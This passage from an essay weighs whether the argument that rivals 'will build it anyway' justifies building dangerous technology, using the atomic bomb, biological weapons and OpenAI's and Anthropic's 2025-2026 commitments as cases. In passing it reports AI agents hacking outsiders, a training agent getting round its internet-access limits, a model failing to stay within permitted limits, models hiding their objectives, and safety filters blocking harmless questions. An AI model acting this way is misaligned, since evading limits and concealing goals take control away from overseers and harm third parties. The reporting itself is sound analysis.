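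Both kinds of adviser knew about the reward when they gave their advice. But advisers who had already formed an opinion would have to knowingly contradict it to earn the money, and many people seem unwilling to do that. Those who know about the reward from the start can find honest-seeming reasons for the option that pays. Gneezy and colleagues found that the bias persisted with even minimal justifications and disappeared only when they removed every justification. That is discouraging for a company, which can always find some reason to build, such as a rival's rumoured model or an encouraging test.

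In 1997 Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described a similar effect on ideas of fairness. In the experiments they reviewed, pairs of people read the same case file, took opposite sides of a lawsuit and bargained over a settlement. Each side's idea of a fair amount tended to favour that side. When people learned which side they were on only after reading the file, they disagreed less and settled more often.

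Before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk about the impossibility of stopping AI, and several of Anthropic's founders worried about AI's dangers before they had a company of their own. Their belief that AI is dangerous therefore deserves some trust, particularly since it is in some ways inconvenient for someone who sells AI. Their belief that their own company is the safer one lacks this support, because they could not have held it before the company existed. An engineer who joined last year with a grant of shares has weighed all the evidence while holding a financial stake in the company.

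### Protecting a judgement

The simplest precaution is to write a judgement down before there is anything to gain from it. Somebody considering a job at a lab could record what they think of its safety plans, and what would make them leave, before hearing the salary. Founders could record how soon they expect rivals to build the same thing before they approach investors. An existing company already has a stake, but each new model creates another, so the company can decide which test results it would accept before it spends money on training. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Silvia Saccardo, who worked on *Bribing the Self*, gives similar advice for financial advisers, recommending that information about commission be delayed and the room for ambiguity reduced.

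Outside review also has some support, since the neutral observers in Zurich came within a few points of the truth. Under most proposals, outside reviewers would judge whether a lab's models are safe. They could also estimate what rivals would do if the lab slowed down, which is the belief the lab has most reason to distort. They should not depend on the lab for their next contract, or they will have a stake too. But reviewers can't correct mistakes that everybody makes. The observers in the charity experiment were no better than the players at estimating how often a refusal would count. If forecasters in general misjudge how fast Chinese companies would move without American ones to follow, consulting more of them will not help.

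Conditions for stopping are most useful when they leave little to interpret. "We will stop if the risk becomes unacceptable" postpones the judgement until the company has the most to lose by stopping. A better condition names a test, a result and the person who decides whether the model has reached it. If the test turns out to measure the wrong thing, the company could change the condition, but only before it starts training a model, and only if outsiders agree and it publishes the old wording beside the new.

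The replacement claim needs a condition too. A lab that says it must build because rivals are months behind should say how far behind they would have to be for it to slow down. If nothing it could learn about its rivals would change its plans, the rivals are not the reason for those plans.

Falk and colleagues advise organisations to make individuals responsible instead of spreading responsibility across a group. They point out that the excuse becomes available when a harmful act does not need every member's support. A lab could reverse that rule by requiring several named people to approve each release and letting any one of them block it. Details such as which option takes effect if nobody objects may matter, so Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, varies the default in a rerun of an earlier experiment on blame in groups that decide in sequence. A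 company's leaders could give their own staff a veto immediately, but one willing company is still enough for the harmful act to go ahead, and changing that would take a law or an agreement.

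## Two earlier cases: the atomic bomb and biological weapons

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb reasoned as the safety-minded labs do now, that if they didn't build it, somebody worse would, in their case Nazi Germany. Nobody had said in advance what news about Germany would be enough to stop the work, and nearly all of them carried on after learning that Germany had no bomb.

### A fear with good grounds

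The fear was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the year before. The German government began a uranium programme in April 1939, months before President Roosevelt heard of the threat, as Quinn (2014) recounts in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. According to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment*, the Americans mostly thought they were catching up until 1942.

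Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, saw that an atomic bomb might be possible but had scruples about building one. He consulted his old teacher in Warsaw, who found nothing wrong with his calculations and said he would never do such work himself, but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat gradually "worked out a rationale", as he recalls in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He reasoned that if the Allies also had a bomb, they could deter Hitler from using his by threatening to retaliate, and he never imagined that the Allies would use theirs.

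Rotblat later called this reasoning a flawed "rationalization". Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, reports that he came to think deterrence would have failed, because Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. The case for joining was therefore wrong about whether Germany would get the bomb, which Rotblat could not have known in 1939, and about what an Allied bomb would achieve if it did. He could have noticed the second mistake at the time.

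### What the Allies learned, and when

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. His warning also supported his request for a faster programme. That same year the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

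By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not disregard the possibility until somebody had explained away the evidence for it. His caution was reasonable, because failing to find a secret programme doesn't prove that there isn't one, but very little short of occupying Germany could have met his standard. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, spoke to members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November, eight months before the first American test, an Allied scientific mission reached Strasbourg and found what Samuel Goudsmit, its chief scientist, called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons.

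The replacement claim was therefore false for most of the project's life, because Germany would not have built the bomb at about the same time, whether or not the Americans did. The American project also made the Soviet one easier, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

### Why they went on

Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined because of Germany stayed after that reason had gone. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people at least had a social conscience, but that they were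 a minority and most scientists were content to let others decide. He later put much of this down to "inertia" in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001).

The original plan was to deter an enemy who had the bomb. Using it to end the war with Japan, which had no bomb, was a different act with a different reason. That reason was serious, and people may change their reasons when the facts change. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, had told him in 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. But most of the scientists never had to decide whether to join for this second purpose, because by then they were already working on the bomb and it was nearly finished.

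### What Rotblat did, and what historians doubt

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. He says that in March he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Hitler. Late in the year James Chadwick, who led the British group, told him that the Germans had abandoned their project, and Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He sailed on Christmas Eve, officially because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

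People often retell this as a simple protest. Several things complicate it:

- Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner. Rotblat himself told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that the remark shocked him but that the news about Germany made him leave.
- In a 1998 interview he said he had realised on arrival that Germany could not match an effort on the American scale, but stayed in case it found a shortcut.
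- Andrew Brown, his biographer, argues that he was partly pushed out. As Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home, and it suited Chadwick to have no foreigners in the British group. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship.
- *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) says that his papers are inconsistent with some aspects of his account.

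He had warned readers in 1985 that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" that were not unimportant. According to Wellerstein, he also went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on the British bomb. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his leaving "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble".

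Chadwick may have been glad to see Rotblat go. That makes Rotblat's departure weaker evidence of how much he would have sacrificed for his principles, but it doesn't mean that he wanted to stay.

### Szilard and the Franck Report

Leo Szilard had helped to start the race. He wrote most of the 1939 letter that Albert Einstein signed, warning Roosevelt about uranium. By 1945 he wanted to prevent the next race, so he stayed in the project and tried to change its course. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but did not persuade him. In June he joined a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck. The committee proposed showing the bomb to the world on uninhabited ground before anyone used it on a city.

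The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, rests on a kind of replacement claim. The committee argued that scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, so the bomb could not remain a "secret weapon" for "more than a few years", and that an arms race was certain without international control. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Others had concluded that America should hurry, but Franck's committee wanted it to seek an agreement while it was ahead. The belief that rivals will soon catch up is as good a reason to negotiate as to race, and perhaps a better reason to negotiate for whoever is in the lead.

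Compton and three other physicists on a panel that advised the government disagreed. In *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though they claimed no special competence in political or military problems. In July Szilard gathered signatures for a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender, but this also failed.

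The individuals who re-examined their reason for joining had no power over the project, while the committee that might have stopped it was discussing how to use the bomb. Szilard's protest reached more people than Rotblat's, because Rotblat could not explain himself and did not publish his story for forty years, but neither protest delayed the bomb.

### Rotblat and the five questions

Rotblat does well on aim, the first of the five questions drawn from Aristotle, because he joined to stop Hitler and left when that purpose had gone. On the second question, his fear fitted what people knew in 1939. His confidence is harder to defend, because he trusted a theory of deterrence that he later thought plainly wrong and, by his own account, kept working for most of a year after he had begun to doubt that there was a race.

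Rotblat behaved better under pressure than almost anyone else at Los Alamos. He left during the war while accused of spying, and the Nuclear Museum says the accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964. But he obeyed the order to keep quiet for longer than he needed to, though it is hard to say how much longer.

His case is weakest on the fifth question, about who bears the danger. He had meant the bomb never to be used, but neither he nor the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had any say in that. He reached this conclusion himself, and after the war he moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide how his work would be applied.

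He seems to have been mistaken, though not rash, to join, and courageous to leave. He was more cautious in judging himself, writing forty years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### The opposite case: giving up first

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines. He supported a treaty that Britain had proposed, but did not wait for it. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins (poisons that living things make), and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

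In 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first agreement to ban a whole class of weapons. It took effect in 1975 but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly enlarged its programme in the early 1970s. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, found that explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the team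 that proved it false. Experiments on self-serving beliefs suggest that people who hold back may think too well of those who don't, and Meselson's early judgement may be an example.

Critics of stopping alone can fairly say that the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, did not follow the American example. A rival has to believe in another country's restraint before it can respond to it, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had thought the American renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and saw that the work had stopped.

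But it doesn't follow that the United States should have carried on. The replacement claim was true, since the Soviet Union was building these weapons whatever America did, but American germs would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones. Vaccines might have, and the ban allowed research on them. Nixon's government also believed that its nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack. So "they will build it anyway" is a reason to build a weapon only if having it makes the rival's version less dangerous. It is unclear whether Nixon's decision encouraged the Soviet expansion. Soviet scientists had their own reason to expand, because they were behind in the new field of genetic engineering.

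The US decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which set a rule that other governments could follow and critics could cite. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the consequences became clear only later.

Nixon is a less appealing subject for the five questions than Rotblat. The announcement gave a worthy aim, but he also wanted credit for peace during the Vietnam War. His fear fitted the danger, since he described weapons with "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A months-long government review supported his confidence that America could do without them, but there was little basis for confidence in Soviet good faith. He was steady, as the toxin decision showed, though a Senate inquiry found in 1975 that a CIA officer had kept some shellfish poison. Americans would have borne the danger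 if he was wrong, but they had at least elected him. The decision was more wise than brave, because his generals had little use for the weapons he gave up.

### What AI's builders and critics have taken from the bomb

Altman's 2015 proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI" took the wartime bomb project as a model of organisation. In 2023 he told The New York Times that OpenAI aspired to the project's level of ambition. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told the same paper that when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos: when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Hinton had stopped saying this by then. Oppenheimer's remark is close to the reason Rotblat heard most often. By contrast, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* uses the project's name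 to warn governments not to race.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, and not every difference favours the labs. The Manhattan Project was a state secret. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and Wellerstein (2012) shows in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that officials censored the Franck Report before the public saw it. AI companies sell their models and outsiders test them, so it is much easier to find out how far behind a rival is. A lab that relies on the replacement claim therefore has less excuse than Groves had for not checking it.

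The physicists' decision to join the bomb project is easier to defend than a founder's decision to start an AI company, because Germany was conquering the physicists' countries and no AI company faces an enemy like that. Germany's surrender also ended the threat of a German bomb, but competition between AI companies has no comparable end point, and a new rival can always replace one that drops out.

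The Los Alamos scientists earned salaries and had no financial stake in the bomb, but curiosity, career and momentum were enough to keep nearly all of them at work. Employees of an AI company have those motives and a financial stake as well, so they should find it harder to re-examine their reason for joining.

The greatest difference between AI and these weapons is that millions of people use AI and want it. When Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969 and the army later destroyed its anthrax, nobody lost a useful product. A lab that stops gives up revenue, and its users lose something they value or move to a competitor. Stopping alone is therefore harder for a lab than it was for the United States. The public is also using AI while people still argue about its dangers, which was never true of the bomb.

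## What the labs promised and what they gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote down some conditions for holding back, years before they had much to lose by it, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos never wrote down what news about Germany would make them stop. Outsiders can therefore compare the companies' words with their conduct. That comparison bears on the fourth of the five questions, whether conduct under pressure matches earlier words, and on the first, because what a company will give up for a purpose is some evidence that it has that purpose.

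### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit with almost no products. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing AGI might become a race without time for proper precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but gave the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

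Keeping this promise could do more for safety than copying a rival's tests. In the race models, much of the danger comes from competitors being close together, so a competitor who joins a rival removes some of the pressure to race. It would also mean giving up Altman's 2015 hope of building advanced AI first.

OpenAI has not announced that it is acting on the clause, though by 2026 Anthropic might have qualified as the kind of rival it describes. In June of that year, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if existing trends held for "only a year or two longer", the world would probably get powerful AI, which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If OpenAI believed him and thought Anthropic safety-conscious, the Charter's example of a trigger would be close to met. OpenAI could reply that Amodei's forecast is not its own, that powerful AI may not be what the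 Charter meant by AGI, and that neither company is clearly ahead.

The trouble with the promise is that these replies are reasonable. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI, and it would make that judgment when it had the most to lose by concluding that the promise applied.

### Second best on purpose

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years came away believing it would not push the frontier forward. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, thought this was the company's explicit policy. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, has described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood from it that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research, but would sell only second-best ones and wait for someone else to release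 something better.

Anthropic's early behaviour fits these accounts. *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to offer Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and its new models now do so routinely.

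According to one of Anthropic's critics, some of its employees replied in a conversation that staying behind was never an explicit commitment, but something the company had generally been trying to do at the time. Amodei's reply to Calvin suggests that he changed his mind. He wrote that a careful company has far more influence from the frontier, and he called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly" rather than something he had always thought.

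The accounts agree with each other and with what Anthropic did in 2022, so Amodei probably did describe some such intention. Nobody has produced a document showing that he promised it. People who invested money or took jobs because of it had reason to expect an announcement when the intention changed, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have made one. An unwritten intention reassures listeners as a promise would, but it doesn't bind the person who states it.

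### Rules with an exit

Both companies have also written rules for testing their models and guarding dangerous ones. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its rules, called the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards would still have to protect people better than the other developer's.

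This makes the replacement claim company policy, and the strength of its reasoning depends on the danger. If anyone can download a model that explains how to grow a deadly virus, a filter on ChatGPT protects few people. Loss of control is different, because a second system that nobody can control adds to the danger from the first.

Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months before OpenAI, though people sometimes cite OpenAI's as a sign that it cares less than Anthropic. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, divided models into safety levels, each with its own precautions, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its precautions fell behind. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's own addition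 to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would publicly admit the danger and press the government to act. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under its third safety level, it also narrowed the kinds of insider theft that its security at that level had to withstand.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it offered published plans for improving safety and regular risk reports.

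Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It said that no single company could achieve the strongest security Anthropic had envisaged without government help, and that governments had been slow to act. Its tests had also been less decisive than it had hoped, and often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Amodei later defended the change, telling Calvin that it was necessary flexibility.

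Some of these reasons are based on new knowledge about the danger, while others only reflect how hard the promise is to keep. The trouble with the tests is a discovery. The difficulty of achieving the best security alone is partly a discovery too, though a company that can't protect a model from thieves has a reason to wait before building it. But it was already clear in 2023 that rivals might carry on, and a promise to pause was worth making then only because of that possibility.

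The new condition also matches a bleak prediction of the race models, that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. American companies are usually only months apart, so a rule that applies only to a company with a significant lead may rarely apply.

Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, the California law that makes AI developers disclose their safety procedures. Calvin complains that the framework is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will write one set of rules for the law and another "for real", and he expects companies to do the same with any future reporting requirement.

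### February to June 2026

In the month when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it also clashed with the Defense Department, which wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for threats to national security.

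Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's stand is the best-confirmed sacrifice by either company, since the evidence comes from the president and the courts. Anthropic lost federal business and has warned investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. It may have gained some admiration from recruits and private customers, but this would have been a dangerous way to seek it. Amodei says the stand could have seriously damaged the company's future.

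Other AI companies could supply what Anthropic would not, but Anthropic did not use that as an excuse. Like George the chemist, it held itself responsible for its own part in the work, even if others would do the work instead. A defender can fairly say that helping with surveillance reduces no danger, whereas a careful developer of frontier AI may reduce some. But Anthropic still has to explain why it doesn't also refuse to build a technology that might kill everyone.

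By Amodei's account, Anthropic also first had models of its Mythos class in February. These models are unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes, and Anthropic offered them only to a limited set of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He thinks Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this, but let many companies repair their systems first. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such holes. This somewhat supports Amodei's view, because defenders had months to prepare before a comparable model was available elsewhere.

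The limited release became public in April, but only Anthropic can confirm the February date. A company can also gain prestige from a model that is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic was signing very large contracts for computing power that spring, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted an expensive new model. The safety reason may still be true, but these factors make it hard to estimate how much Anthropic gave up.

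Anthropic's biology filters are easier to check, because anyone can run into them. To stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, the company accepts that the filters will also block many harmless questions. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, says that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He also says Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. The filters are in Anthropic's interest too, since one attack traced to Claude could ruin the company.

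Part of the burden falls on people who never chose it, including researchers with legitimate questions. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters have a similar effect. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company could not use Claude to analyse the attack and had to use a version of GLM instead.

### OpenAI's pauses

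OpenAI's largest sacrifices came after that attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. According to *Path to Astra*, its September 2026 post, it also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models and stopped using them with outside tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do.

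OpenAI confirms the pauses, but the reason for shelving the model comes from press reports. The commercial cost seems real. In late October, Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would stay ahead at least until OpenAI's next releases.

A company has little choice but to pause when its systems have just attacked someone else's, and a Senate inquiry had opened by then. An article in The American Conservative notes that OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety and the need for more cooperation with government, and suggests that its growing losses had something to do with the delay. That may be true of the share sale, but losses are a poor explanation for shelving a nearly finished product that would have brought in money.

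### Six weeks

Anthropic faced no such emergency when it made its announcement on 30 November 2026. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time (reprinted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Alignment means getting a model to act on human intentions and values. Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January.

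*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* says the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing continued. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more powerful one. Smaller research projects went on, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

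Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but it looks smaller beside METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the company makes two years of its former progress in one. Stopping everything for six weeks, which Anthropic did not do, would lose it about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate, or less than a quarter of the extra progress it makes in a year at the faster pace.

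*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical programmer's newsletter Tech Trenches, makes the best case against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. On 26 October the company mentioned the delay in its share-offering documents as a risk to investors, and after the shares were on sale it presented the delay as an example of leadership. Meanwhile it kept releasing products that bring in money. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and two more models came out ten days before the listing.

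The newsletter's writer concedes that something probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. He also notes that Anthropic's warnings tend to fall near product launches and financing, though he says he can't prove that anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because the company spent most of 2026 launching products and preparing to sell shares, so almost any essay would have fallen near one or the other.

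The Associated Press reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding them to its funds' benchmarks that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused. Investors evidently did not think the delay would cost them much. They may have been wrong, or they may have liked better protection against theft of the company's most valuable property, its model.

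### Nine criticisms and nine answers

Calvin published his list on 19 October, while Anthropic was dealing with complaints about a bill it had drafted for Congress. He asked what sort of company Anthropic is and listed nine things that he thought its professed caution could not explain. Amodei answered two days later.

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own team designing chips | Ordinary business, older than his call to slow down |
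| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research | The same |
| It dropped its promise to slow or stop alone | Necessary flexibility |
| It wrote a weaker set of rules to comply with the law | Necessary flexibility |
| It told Congress that misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained its models' hacking of outsiders | Could have handled it better |
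| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have handled it better |
| It drafted a federal bill that would override much state law | Could have handled it better |

The answer to the first four is weak. Calvin was asking whether a company that wants the industry to slow down would spend so much to speed up, not complaining that the deals broke a promise, so pointing out that the spending came first doesn't answer him.

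Amodei answered the list as a whole with nine decisions from the same year that he thinks helped safety and hurt business. Three are the Mythos delay, the biology filters and the refusal of the Defense Department. He also counts Anthropic's support for SB 53, which it wanted to be stronger, its long public reports on risk, and his June essay calling for government power to block the release of dangerous models, which drew intense attacks. Anthropic has also supported limits on selling chips to China, which annoys suppliers it depends on, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries. The last decision is its gift of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. A 5% stake would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that people expected in October.

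Several of these decisions have a second motive. Limits on chip sales hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and its reports on risk impress regulators and recruits. Amodei grants that one could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz does not think any of them was a scheme, though he believes that in several cases other considerations, some invisible to outsiders, forced Anthropic's decision. He thinks both the sacrifices and the disappointments were real.

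Amodei's reply is persuasive against anyone who thinks Anthropic cares only about money, but less persuasive against Calvin. Nearly all of Amodei's examples concern how Anthropic releases, sells or talks about its models. Calvin's first five concern how fast it makes them more powerful, which a company could do too quickly even if it handled every release admirably.

### What Anthropic told investors

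Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which American companies must file before first selling shares to the public. It published the 335-page filing on 26 October. About 93 pages concern risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic wants investors' money for a race towards AI that acts more independently, and admits that safety may not keep up.

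Much of this is what lawyers put in any prospectus to protect the company, but some of it is more specific. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". Its models already write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and it says it might not have enough time to evaluate new ones properly. Mowshowitz sees "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors, as the core of the business plan. He reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. He also finds that the company does not commit to slowing the frontier alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators.

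In November Amodei asked Congress for limits on this same loop. The two documents are compatible, since a company can think it must go ahead while others do and still want a rule that stops everyone. But they show what Anthropic expects to do if Congress does nothing.

Anthropic's owners can't easily force it to race. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and an independent trust will elect most of the board. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the purpose with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Directors of an ordinary corporation who distrusted Musk, he says, would still have had a duty to accept an offer so far above what the company was worth.

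This protection makes Anthropic more answerable for its speed, because its leaders can't plausibly blame shareholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that experts say the structure leaves the company wide leeway to judge its own benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, says "the real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

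The contracts for computing power are a stronger pressure. The Wall Street Journal's figures, which Mowshowitz quotes, show that Anthropic has about $450 billion of cloud computing to pay for over seven to ten years, most of it under contracts it can't cancel. That includes $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Mowshowitz puts all such commitments at roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI (the company that makes Grok) about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines are running. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

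These contracts make it hard for Anthropic to retreat, like the trenches behind Aristotle's troops, except that Anthropic chose to sign them. It can afford a six-week pause in training because it can use the machines to serve customers in the meantime, but it might not be able to afford a pause long enough for rivals to take those customers. In June it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, less than a third of the value of the cloud contracts.

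Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the charge that they are in it for the money. They might still want power, fame or to be the people who built frontier AI. The promise also doesn't cover thousands of employees, whose shares are worth more if the next model succeeds.

### The charge of protecting incumbents

When companies ask for their own industry to be regulated, economists often suspect that the rules will hurt newcomers more. A writer in The American Conservative makes this charge against Amodei. Large companies can afford testing, auditors and waiting periods that would ruin a small one. Free models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic, and the writer wonders whether they are the real target. Amodei has also asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that labs can discuss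 safety with each other, but competitors allowed to discuss their pace might also agree on how little to spend.

He offers two precedents. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. Struggling railway companies pushed for a law requiring them to publish their rates, which made it easy to catch any company that secretly offered customers a discount. Amodei wants labs to disclose information too, so that outsiders can verify their safety commitments.

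The writer's claim that labs want to slow down because racing loses them money may fit OpenAI, but it does not fit Anthropic. Anthropic's loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 came mostly from an accounting rule, under which a rise in the company's value increased what it owed to holders of its convertible notes. Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. The timing of Amodei's call for a slower pace fits the writer's argument better. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, and Amodei first made the call on 12 September, ten days before Claude Opus 5.5 improved his company's position.

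The rules Amodei proposed in November would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a small model would be exempt. He also opposed using federal law to stop states from going further, and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Someone designing rules to protect incumbents would probably have wanted both the limit on states and the weaker liability.

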